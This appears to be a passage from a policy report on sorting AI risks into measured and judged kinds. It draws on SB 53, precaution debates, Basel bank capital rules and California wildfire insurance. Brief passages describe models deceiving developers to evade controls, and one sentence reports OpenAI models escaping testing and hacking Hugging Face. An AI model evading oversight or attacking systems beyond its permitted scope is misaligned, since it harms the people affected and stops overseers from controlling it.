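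People can also challenge a rule in court for being too lax. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that EU judges have used quantitative thresholds in such challenges to regulatory acts, and that this approach is legally sound but cannot do justice to the principle. A claimant worried about a risk that nobody can quantify would probably struggle under this approach.

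### Making the producer supply the evidence

In most cases, European consumers who think a product is dangerous have to show that it is. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU law, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. Producers can't sell these until an authority approves them, a requirement called *prior authorisation*. The authority treats the product as hazardous until the company shows otherwise through scientific work. This gives the company a reason to find out about the risk, whereas a company that can sell until someone proves harm may prefer not to know. The European Commission thought the arrangement suited some products but rejected it as a general rule.

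In the EU, a company must also submit a safety assessment and get authorisation before it grows or sells a genetically modified crop. Under an international protocol agreed in January 2000, a country may refuse to import a modified organism even if scientists are uncertain about its effects.

The EU once had a lighter procedure for foods made from genetically modified crops if they were "substantially equivalent" to existing foods. The European Court of Justice upheld it on the condition that the foods posed no risk to human health, according to *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*. A licensing system for AI would need a similar procedure for updated models, because developers update their models constantly. Somebody would have to decide whether an updated model was still close enough to the approved one, which could be hard because a small change in training can have a large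 effect on what a model does.

Medicines are the most tempting precedent for AI, but they differ from it in that a new drug already has a small loss record when it is approved, because the company has tested it on volunteers. If 3,000 people take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three puts the risk at no more than about 1 in 1,000. But a trial of that size has about a 74 per cent chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

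No developer can run the equivalent of a drug trial for an AI catastrophe. It can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards block the request, but it can't learn from these tests how many people will try to build a weapon or how many will succeed. A law that required proof of safety to the standard of a drug trial would amount to a ban. A workable licence would have to rely on capability tests, safeguard checks and someone's judgement about the remaining risk.

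### SB 53 and its definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, is an example of weak precaution. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

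The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
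- carrying out a cyber-attack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves both harm of the specified size and at least one of the three kinds of conduct, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as if any one were enough. A model that wrongly denied 10,000 people medical treatment could cause far more than 50 deaths without creating a catastrophic risk under the statute.

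The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched scenarios, much as the Pfizer court excluded conjecture, and a developer can apply it without a loss record. New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed by its sponsors, had a narrower test for liability, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That test would be harder to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, because someone would have to judge whether it was probable.

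Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what level of capability would worry them and what they would do about it. They must follow the framework and review it every year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. But developers set their own thresholds and don't need anyone's permission to release a model.

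*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". A government may entrench bad rules if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that later laws could draw on. This requirement is similar to the European Commission's condition that somebody keep doing the research.

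The weakest part of SB 53 is probably its list of *critical safety incidents*, which developers must report within 15 days. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and two of those require death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers might not qualify if it hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer. Near misses like this are the most useful evidence available about a catastrophe that has not happened. OpenAI originally opposed the law, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after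 the hack*).

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, and California may soon go much further. On 18 November 2026, Newsom's office recommended that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design new AI without human input. These are only recommendations, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). California currently has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Moses adds that the state's bills usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 might not apply until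 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators treated it as urgent.

### When every option carries a risk

Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk that nobody can rule out. A regulator who blocks a new drug may prevent deaths from its side effects while allowing deaths that the drug would have prevented. A regulator required to avoid any unproven danger could therefore neither approve the drug nor block it.

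A freeze on frontier AI has the same problem. It might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay medical research and better defences against cyber-attacks, or hand the lead to developers in countries that ignore the freeze. In Sunstein's view, people who find strong precaution helpful usually do so because they notice the risks of the new technology and overlook the risks of going without it. Weak precaution avoids this objection, but largely because it gives so little guidance. It rejects the view that governments should always wait for certainty, which few people hold.

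Sunstein accepted a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, instead of concluding that governments should always calculate expected costs and benefits. The rule draws on *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a company release a model now or hold it back for a year of safety work. Releasing it now might cause a disaster that kills a million people, and the extra year would prevent this. But the delay would also hold up a medical treatment, and 1,000 people would certainly die as a result. The worst outcome of delay is 1,000 deaths, compared with a million for release, so a regulator following maximin would choose delay.

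With a probability *p* for the disaster, the regulator could compare expected deaths instead. Release is worse if

p × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

or whenever *p* is above 0.1 per cent. If analysts knew only that *p* lay between 1 and 5 per cent, Sunstein's bounded uncertainty, ordinary arithmetic would favour delay without any help from maximin. If they knew that *p* was one in a million, release would cost one expected life and delay 1,000, yet maximin would still choose delay. That would be a terrible bargain, and it shows why Sunstein confined the rule to cases where the probabilities are missing. Maximin makes a difference only when the regulator can't tell which side of 0.1 per cent the risk is on.

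The rule also needs the precaution to be much less dangerous than the thing it prevents. If the model could have stopped a pandemic that would otherwise kill a million people, the worst outcomes with and without the precaution are equally bad, and maximin can't choose between them. Anyone who wants a particular answer can look for a bad enough scenario under the option they oppose. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), tried to prevent this by counting only realistic threats. Following John Rawls, he also required that people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. This last condition is hard to meet for a permanent freeze on AI, given how much people hope to gain from AI in medicine alone, but much easier to meet for a few months of testing.

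### Narayanan and Kapoor on justifying restrictions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should reject burdensome restrictions aimed at preventing extinction from AI. Their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) concerns the legitimacy of state power as well as statistics. They write that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials tell a company that it may not publish its model, they owe it an explanation, and citing experts who see a 10 per cent chance of extinction isn't an explanation unless those experts can say how they arrived at the number.

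Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. Forecasters can count past cases, but no past case resembles it. They can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously.

Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. People within each group also disagreed. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12 per cent or more and a quarter said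 0.25 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

A good record on other questions wouldn't show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters' answers differ on only one event in 100, and then only slightly. The more accurate forecaster's average advantage is at most about 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of a point on a common scoring rule, while luck moves a single score by about 0.3 points. It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart.

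Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, including when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI experts gave this about a 9 per cent chance by 2025, and superforecasters gave it about 2 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

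These results weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They advised anyone who took the tournament seriously to prefer the superforecasters' lower numbers, arguing that skilled forecasters usually predict better than subject experts. The superforecasters didn't do so on AI progress. But someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about the risk of extinction, so the Olympiad result gives no reason to treat 3 per cent as a measurement.

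A more serious difficulty is that both sides lack probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no loss record for that claim either. They answer the related worry that forecasters may underestimate the danger by putting the burden of evidence on those who want to limit freedom. That is a respectable view about who should have to prove what, but it doesn't show that leaving developers alone is safer.

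The Pfizer judgment shows another way to meet the demand for justification. Pfizer also faced a costly restriction because of a danger that many experts doubted. The court required scientific evidence, published reasons and a decision by people with political responsibility, but it did not require a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that banning one feed additive is minor compared with stopping AI development, and that a restriction needs more justification the greater its burden. The Commission's proportionality condition supports this response. On this view, SB 53 is fairly easy to defend because its reports would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of that kind. An emergency shutdown power needs a stronger justification, and an indefinite freeze needs a very strong one.

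### Howell's case for learning from experience

Bronwyn Howell reaches a similar conclusion about broad restrictions with a different argument. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024), she observes that regulators always know less than the companies they regulate, but with AI, the companies are still discovering what their products can do. She counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU AI Act and found that its only references to uncertainty were to legal uncertainty. Companies can produce all the required documents and still fail to foresee the harm that eventually happens.

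At its strongest, her argument is that a general rule made in advance protects people only from the harms its drafters imagined. Rules for specific uses can draw on what doctors, banks or transport regulators know, and officials can correct them as real failures appear. Compensation works even for a harm that no one foresaw, because a court needs to know only what happened. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also argues from *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. It would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while collecting evidence, and avoid new mandates whose costs might be irreversible.

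This is persuasive for harms like a chatbot's bad refund advice, which are small, frequent and possible to put right. Customers complain, companies compensate them, and everyone learns from the mistakes. But option value can favour caution just as easily. A legislature can repeal a testing requirement, even if some start-ups never recover from it, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. If those copies turn out to be dangerous, regulators who waited for information to keep their options open will be too late to stop the release.

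By the rule of three, it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to show from loss records alone that the annual chance of one is below 1 per cent, and AI would have to stay equally dangerous throughout. Loss records could settle the question sooner only if a catastrophe happened. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

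Precaution can also prevent learning. A regulator that keeps every advanced model off the market will collect no evidence about how people use them. Staged release is a partial solution. The developer gives a model first to a few hundred vetted users, then to a few thousand, and stops if something goes wrong, much as a drug company enlarges its trials. This would reveal common failures while few people are exposed to them, but it would reveal much less about deliberate misuse, because someone planning to build a weapon is unlikely to be among the first vetted users.

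## Earlier attempts to sort hazards by how well they are known

People tried to treat hazards differently according to how well they understood them long before anyone suggested doing so for AI. One sociologist looked at which hazards insurers refuse to cover, and two risk researchers compared hazards on nine features. Banking regulators count how often something trades, and California made insurers use 20 years of past losses. The banking and Californian rules are the most useful comparisons because companies had to follow them and could make money by getting round them.

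### Beck and the refusal of insurance

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued from the 1980s onwards that industrial societies had begun to produce dangers that nobody could calculate or insure. *Ulrich Beck* (Sørensen, 2018) places these dangers at the centre of Beck's theory, whereas most risk research deals with dangers that statistics can describe. In *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, Beck contrasts them with risks that actuaries can determine precisely and insurers can compensate. The "manufactured uncertainties" of the title result from human decisions, and individuals can't opt out of them.

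Beck's practical test for telling the two apart was whether private insurers refused coverage. He reasoned that a loss they consider too large or too unpredictable to cover is no longer a calculable risk. Nuclear power was one of his main examples. The test has some appeal because an insurer that misjudges a danger loses its own money, while a manufacturer or a minister loses little by calling something safe.

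Beck offered this as social theory, not as a rule for regulators, but researchers could check it against what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, Ericson and Doyle (2004) studied how American insurers and the government responded. They found that insurers compensated the losses reasonably well. Insurers and the government then reorganised the market so that many customers could still buy terrorism cover, with the government ultimately bearing the risk. Ericson and Doyle concluded that this contradicted much of what Beck had said about catastrophes and insurance.

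The timing of insurers' decisions is also a problem for Beck's test. After the attacks, many insurers removed terrorism from their ordinary policies, just when they had learned more about it. Many of them resumed covering it because in November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer the cover and committed the federal government to paying most of the largest losses. By Beck's test, terrorism was calculable in August 2001, incalculable in early 2002 and calculable again in 2003.

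Beck could reply that a market that needs government backing supports his case. Ericson and Doyle's finding that the insurance system was fragile also helps him somewhat. Insurers' decisions under uncertainty caused shortages of cover and excluded some customers, so insurers sometimes added to the uncertainty they were supposed to reduce.

The philosophers Scott Campbell and Greg Currie defended risk analysis against Beck's whole theory in *Against Beck* (2006). A defender of risk analysis can accept that insurers refuse some hazards and still deny that those hazards are incalculable. Insurers may refuse a well-measured risk just because the possible loss is too large, and they covered nuclear plants when there was almost no record of accidents. Beck's test does not distinguish hazards that are too large to insure from those that are too unpredictable.

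Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, objects that Beck relies on a few extreme examples, such as nuclear accidents and genetic technology, and does not consistently separate calculable risks from hypothetical dangers. Insurers' broad AI exclusions also fail to separate the two, so a law based on Beck's insurability test would treat a chatbot's bad refund advice as incalculable, although a company could easily count the chatbot's mistakes.

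Companies could also manipulate the test easily. A developer that wanted lighter rules could buy a policy with a very low coverage limit and present it as proof that its risks were insurable. Regulators would have to set a minimum amount of cover, and they would need their own estimate of the possible loss to do so.

In the lecture *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) distinguished terrorism from ecological and financial dangers because terrorists exploit a society's weaknesses on purpose, while the other dangers are side effects. People who misuse AI also exploit weaknesses on purpose. Because attackers look for the weakest system, past attacks are a poorer guide to future attacks than past robotaxi crashes are to future crashes.

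### Klinke and Renn's classes of risk

Two German researchers, Klinke and Renn, sort hazards into classes by the features of the hazard itself rather than by what insurers do about it. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* sets out these classes and recommends a strategy for each. Klinke and Renn had first published the scheme in 2002, and it grew out of work for a council that advises the German government on global environmental change.

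The scheme begins with nine features of a hazard. The first three are the probability of damage, its extent and how uncertain the estimates of both are. The next four are how widely the damage would spread, how long it would last, whether anyone could reverse it and how long it would take to appear. The last two, which are social, are whether the risk falls on different people from those who benefit and how likely the hazard is to provoke public conflict.

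Klinke and Renn argued that everyday hazards with small, well-known and reversible effects need only routine regulation. At the other extreme, they thought some hazards were so bad that governments should ban them. They sorted the rest into six classes, which they named after figures from Greek mythology.

| Class | What puts a hazard in it | Examples | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very large damage, low probability, both fairly well known | Nuclear plants, dams | Risk-based |
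| Cyclops | Large and fairly well-known damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Genetically modified crops | Precautionary |
| Pandora | Both uncertain, with damage that is widespread, lasting and hard to reverse | Persistent chemical pollutants | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | Large and likely damage that appears only after a long delay | Climate change | Discursive |
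| Medusa | Low expected damage but strong public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

A *risk-based* strategy ranks hazards by estimated probability and damage and reduces the worst first. A *precautionary* strategy limits how far and how fast a hazard can spread while researchers learn more, and favours reversible steps. A *discursive* strategy relies on public discussion, because the main obstacle is that people ignore a danger or disagree about whether to accept it.

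Different tests classify nuclear power differently. Beck used it as an example of a danger beyond calculation, while Klinke and Renn put it in a class where the probability and extent of damage are both fairly well known. Their scheme doesn't require a loss record, because engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The proposal to sort AI risks by loss records uses a narrower test, so it would treat a well-engineered system with few accidents as a judged risk.

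Ordinary robotaxi collisions would probably need only routine regulation under this scheme. A model with published weights that might help someone make a weapon looks more like Pandora, because nobody can estimate the harm well or recall the copies. But someone who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated would put the same model under Medusa and recommend public discussion instead of restrictions. A regulator choosing between those two classes would need to know whether the expected damage is low, which is what the two sides disagree about.

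CV-screening tools don't fit easily into any of Klinke and Renn's classes. The harm is immediate, unlike the delayed harm of the Cassandra class, but rejected applicants seldom learn of it, so it persists unnoticed, as slow hazards do. The benefits and harms are also unequally distributed, since the employer saves money and the applicant misses out on the job. The proposal doesn't account for that kind of unfairness, while Klinke and Renn's scheme at least requires officials to consider it.

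The scheme remained advisory, so there is no record of companies trying to manipulate it. Renn later led the writing of a broader framework for the Swiss-based International Risk Governance Council. Researchers tried that framework on genetically modified organisms, stem cells, nature tourism and Europe's gas network, and the council revised it afterwards. Those trials could show whether officials found the framework useful, but not how well it would resist manipulation by a company with billions of dollars at stake.

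### The Basel test for banks' models

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold *capital*, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards for how much they must hold. Its rules let banks calculate part of this amount with their own models. Since a bank could save money with an optimistic model, the committee restricts what banks may model.

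The restriction applies to each *risk factor*, a market rate or price that affects the value of what the bank holds, such as the five-year interest rate in euros. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank tests each factor every quarter. The factor passes if either of these is true:

- The bank can identify at least 24 real prices over a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four.
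- The bank can identify at least 100 real prices over the previous 12 months.

A real price can come from a sale the bank made, a verifiable sale between independent parties, or a quote at which someone has promised to trade, but not from the bank's own estimate of what something is worth. Only one real price a day counts.

A factor that fails is *non-modellable*. The bank can still hold the investment, but it must devise a scenario in which the factor moves at least as severely as its models assume for a period of market stress, and hold enough capital to cover the loss. If the supervisor accepts none of the bank's scenarios, the bank must assume the largest possible loss.

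The bank can't assume that such losses would be independent. For most non-modellable factors, with individual stress losses L₁, L₂ and so on, the combined charge is

√[(0.6 × ΣL)² + 0.64 × ΣL²].

Ten factors with a stress loss of $1 million each would require √(36 + 6.4), or about $6.5 million, in capital. The figure would be √10, or about $3.2 million, if the losses were independent, and $10 million if they all happened together. The committee therefore makes banks hold capital against the possibility that poorly known risks will cause losses together, which is also the main worry when many companies depend on one AI model.

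Banks complained about *cliff effects*, in which a tiny change in the data causes a large change in the capital a bank must hold. A bond with 23 prices may fail where one with 24 well-spaced prices would pass, although the bank knows almost as much about it. The committee's 2016 version was stricter, since a factor also failed if it went more than a month between prices. After banks objected that ordinary lulls in trading would disqualify many factors, the committee replaced the one-month limit with the 90-day condition in 2019 and added the option of 100 prices.

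Under that option, a factor could pass without a single price from the last seven months. A market has about 21 trading days a month, so a factor that traded every day for five months and then stopped would have about 100 prices. The supervisor can still reject data that passes the count if it is unsuitable for the bank's model. An AI law that set a minimum number of miles or claims would need to give the regulator a similar power, or a company could qualify with a record from software it no longer used.

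Banks also complained about data pooling. No single bank sees enough trades in a thin market, so banks may need to buy records from a vendor that collects them from many banks. The Basel Committee allows this if an auditor checks the vendor's prices and the vendor tells the bank how many prices it observed and on what dates. If the audit is unsatisfactory, the supervisor can stop banks from using the vendor's data, and a factor might then fail at several banks at once. Insurers and AI developers would face much the same problem if they shared incident records, and they would also have to agree on what counts as an incident.

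Banks can also influence the result by how they group prices. Interest rates differ by the length of a loan, so a bank can use standard groups, or *buckets*, such as all loans from four to seven years, and count every price in a bucket towards any rate within it. A six-year rate could therefore pass using prices for loans of four and a half years. Narrower buckets make a bank's model more accurate, which helps the model pass a separate accuracy test, but they leave fewer prices in each bucket. The committee acknowledges this trade-off and leaves banks to manage it. This is the same reference class problem as in the robotaxi figures, and AI companies would have the same incentive to choose whichever grouping gave them enough data.

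A bank can split a factor, which makes the rules more flexible than a simple pass or fail. If a company's bond rarely trades, the bank can model the movement of similar bonds that trade often and apply the stress charge only to the difference between those bonds and the company's. The Basel Committee also lets a bank use a smaller set of factors with long histories, provided they explain at least 75 per cent of what the full model does. A regulator could similarly split the risks of a robotaxi service entering a new city. It might count ordinary collisions as measured, based on experience elsewhere, and set stricter conditions for unfamiliar hazards such as snow or freeway work zones.

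The test works worst in a crisis, when people stop trading, prices disappear and many factors can fail it together. Banks would then need more capital just when it was hardest to raise. The Basel Committee allows supervisors to keep treating such factors as modellable, but only in extraordinary circumstances and without letting capital requirements fall. Data on AI could disappear in the same way, because a company may suspend its service after a serious accident, as Waymo did on freeways, and stop adding to the record that regulators need.

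Even a factor that passes easily may be dangerous. The count measures how often people trade something, so a bond can have a price every day for years and then collapse. AI models present the same problem, since millions of harmless conversations a day provide plenty of evidence about ordinary errors but very little about whether one user will succeed in building a weapon.

The committee gives 1 January 2023 as the date its rules took effect, but each country has to adopt them separately and several have delayed, so evidence about how the test works in practice is limited.

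### California's 20-year average

California went further than the Basel Committee and required insurers to base wildfire prices on past losses. An insurer there needs the state's approval before it raises home insurance rates. The California Code of Regulations' *Catastrophe Adjustment* required insurers to replace each year's catastrophe losses with a long-term average, covering at least 20 years for homeowners' fire insurance. This stopped an insurer from raising prices sharply after one bad year, and anyone with the records could check the calculation.

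A 20-year average of losses responds slowly when the risk changes. Suppose an insurer loses $10 million a year to wildfires for 19 years and then $500 million in the twentieth. Its average rises from $10 million to $34.5 million. If a drier climate and new houses near forests mean that such a year now comes once every five years, the expected loss is $108 million a year, about three times what the insurer is allowed to charge for. If the bad year was bad luck, customers will overpay until it drops out of the average two decades later.

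California faced roughly this situation after 2017. According to Milliman (2022), an actuarial firm, the fires of 2017 and 2018 destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 structures and wiped out insurers' profits on California home insurance from the previous 26 years about twice over. Insurers' trade groups argued that the 20-year rule caused sudden price rises and gave companies a reason to drop risky homes (Insurance Journal, *Report from California Insurers Calls for More Freedom*, 2022). They also pointed out that a homeowner who fitted a fire-resistant roof might wait many years for the lower risk to show up in past losses.

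Large insurers, including State Farm and Allstate, stopped selling new home policies in the state. Many homeowners had to turn to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, which charges more for narrower cover. The rule was one of several causes. The California Department of Insurance's *Natural Catastrophe Resiliency Study Information and Recommendations* (2026) also lists rising construction costs and decades of building in places likely to burn as causes, and notes that catastrophe losses have reduced the choice of insurance across the country.

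In December 2024 California announced that insurers could use *catastrophe models* to price wildfire coverage. The California Department of Insurance says these models estimate the probability of losses by simulating thousands of plausible disasters, using the science of how fires spread and what they damage. If a model simulated 10,000 years of fires and an insurer's customers lost $1 trillion in total, the insurer would use $100 million as its expected yearly loss. The new rule also requires models to account for precautions by homeowners and communities, according to the department's *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation*.

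California already accepted models for earthquakes, and the California Code of Regulations' *Use of Catastrophe Models* now also lists flood and terrorism. The state had therefore been sorting hazards by their evidence for years. It allowed simulations for disasters too rare for past losses to give a reliable average, but required loss records for wildfire because there seemed to be enough fires to count. Every other state already let insurers use catastrophe models for wildfire, as the California Department of Insurance (2025) pointed out when it finished reviewing the first three models.

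In return for using a model, an insurer must promise to cover more homes in high-risk areas. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, lists three ways to comply. An insurer can sell enough policies in those areas to reach 85 per cent of its statewide market share, increase its policies there by 5 per cent, or grow by 5 per cent by taking customers from the FAIR Plan. For example, an insurer with 10 per cent of California's market would meet the first target with 8.5 per cent of the policies in high-risk areas.

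### Results in California by late 2026

By March 2026, 12 companies had applied to use the new rules and the state had approved eight, according to the California Department of Insurance. Toth (2026), in *After 3 Years of Retreat, Insurance Capacity Is Returning to California*, reports that nine insurers had committed to expand by September, including six of the ten largest groups. The FAIR Plan was still growing, but more slowly. It added about 12,000 home policies in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than 54,000 in its busiest quarter, in early 2025. Toth has an interest in the reform because he founded a company that sells wildfire risk models to insurers, but the figures suggest that fewer people are being forced out of the ordinary market.

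Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, is much more critical. It estimated in September 2026 that insurers had promised only 12,189 new policies since January 2025, while requesting or obtaining $571 million in rate increases. Balber (2026), in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, works this out at $47,000 per policy. That comparison is misleading, because existing customers pay most of the increases and some of the money covers a real increase in fire risk. The policy count is also uncertain. The group's own actuary told Sumagaysay that the method was "not an exact science", and the state called the numbers incomplete and premature. Toth reports that Mercury alone had committed to 38,000 new policies, so the two sides are evidently counting different things. The state could settle much of this by publishing actual sales, which it had not done by then.

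Insurers can game the new rules more easily than the old average. Of the ten companies that asked for increases, only five promised to sell more policies, and some of the rest said they already met the 85 per cent target. Consumer Watchdog (2024) had warned that the rules were full of loopholes and gave the public no meaningful review of privately owned models. An insurer that can choose among three approved models also has a reason to pick whichever supports the highest price. The state is now funding a public wildfire model, which regulators could compare with the private ones.

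Models can also be wrong. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 killed 31 people and caused roughly $40 billion in insured losses, more than any earlier wildfire. Flames spread from house to house through dense neighbourhoods, and Toth concedes that the risk insurers had modelled "did not match the risk arriving". The fires came within weeks of the reform, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the new rules. Home insurance has also stayed expensive for those with the least choice, since the FAIR Plan raised its rates by 29.1 per cent in 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *FAIR Plan rate hike adds to California homeowners' insurance strain*).

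California may now change course again. Jane Kim, who won the November election for insurance commissioner, will review the reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). She wants a public fund to take over wildfire cover, using the $3–6 billion that Californians already pay for it each year (Ding, 2026, *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance*). The insured losses from January 2025 would use up between seven and thirteen years of those premiums.

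The 20-year average shows that a long record can make a law less accurate if the hazard is changing. Wildfire risk changed over decades, and the rule still failed to keep up. AI risk could change faster, because a company can replace its model in a few months. The lesson of the catastrophe models is harder to apply to AI, because modellers can check wildfire simulations against thousands of real fires, but someone simulating an AI takeover would have to invent most of the steps. Approving such a simulation would make a risk estimated by judgment look measured without adding any evidence.

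### Clarity, gaming and change

| Test | Clarity | Room for gaming | Response to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck: do private insurers refuse it? | Poor, because policies can be silent or cover only part of a loss | Large, because insurers and customers write the contracts | Fast, but often for commercial or political reasons |
| Klinke and Renn: which class does it fit? | Poor, because officials weigh nine features | Moderate, because interest groups can dispute the class | Depends on officials reviewing it |
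| Basel: are there enough real prices? | Good | Moderate, through buckets and the choice of data | Quarterly, but unreliable when trading stops |
| California: what is the 20-year average? | Good | Small | Very slow |
| California: what does an approved model predict? | Moderate, because outsiders can't easily check it | Larger, through the choice of model and loose sales targets | Faster, if the model is right |

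The 20-year average was slow to respond and hard to manipulate because it relied on past events that nobody could change. Any rule that responds quickly has to let someone decide which recent evidence matters, and companies will try to influence that decision. The Basel test is probably the best compromise of the five for AI. It uses a public number, is repeated often and lets a supervisor overrule a misleading pass. Failing it makes an activity more expensive but doesn't ban it, so a mistake near the threshold does limited damage. However, extra capital would be a weak response to a possible mass-casualty event because money can't undo the deaths.

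A law that copied the Basel test could penalize safety improvements if it counted crashes. Suppose regulators treated a robotaxi fleet's risk as measured only if the fleet had at least 100 injury crashes in the previous year. Waymo, with about ten a month, would qualify. If it halved its crash rate, it would have only about 60 a year and would move to the stricter rules. The Basel test avoids this problem because it counts prices, which banks observe whether or not they lose money. The nearest equivalent for robotaxis is miles driven with complete crash reporting, perhaps 100 million in the past year on the same kind of road. Regulators would still have to decide which software updates were large enough to restart the count.

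## The argument for separate rules, premise by premise

Bank supervisors and California's insurance regulator go to the trouble of sorting risks because they expect better decisions in return. Whether AI regulators should expect the same depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Some AI risks are measured, and others are only judged.
2. Legal tools that work well for one kind work badly for the other.
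3. Officials can tell the two kinds apart at a tolerable cost.
4. Separate rules do better than a single scale graded by severity.

If all four premises are true, the law should regulate measured and judged AI risks differently. If premise 2 is false, there is no point in separating the two kinds. If premise 4 is false, regulators could get the same benefit more simply by asking how bad each harm might be. The next section tests premise 3.

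### Mixed hazards in one system

Premise 1 is hard to deny as a statement about hazards. Waymo's cars have had well over a hundred injury crashes, while nobody has yet carried out a mass-casualty attack with an AI model's help. The premise is harder to apply to the systems that companies release, because one system usually carries both kinds of risk. A robotaxi fleet that has ordinary collisions every week could also block every junction in a city if an attacker took control of it. A general-purpose model gives wrong answers that its developer could count, and it might also help someone design a pathogen.

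A supporter can reply that the law should classify hazards rather than systems, as insurers already roughly do. In the grid of AI hazards that CSIS reproduces, product or general liability insurance covers injuries from a defective AI product, cyber insurance covers privacy breaches, and employment practices insurance covers discriminatory hiring. A company can therefore hold three policies against different harms from the same model.

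Sorting by hazard instead of by product makes the law more complex. Suppose a company sells three products, each with six significant hazards. Officials would make three decisions if they sorted by product and 18 if they sorted by hazard. If each product has four major updates a year and officials recheck every hazard after each update, they would make 72 decisions a year for this one company.

Companies would also dispute which category an incident belongs to. If a hacker disables a robotaxi's brakes and it hits a pedestrian, the company will call the accident a collision if collisions have the lighter rules, while the regulator may call it a cyber-attack. Sometimes nobody will know which category is right. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the victim of an attack using AI-written malware may never learn that AI was involved.

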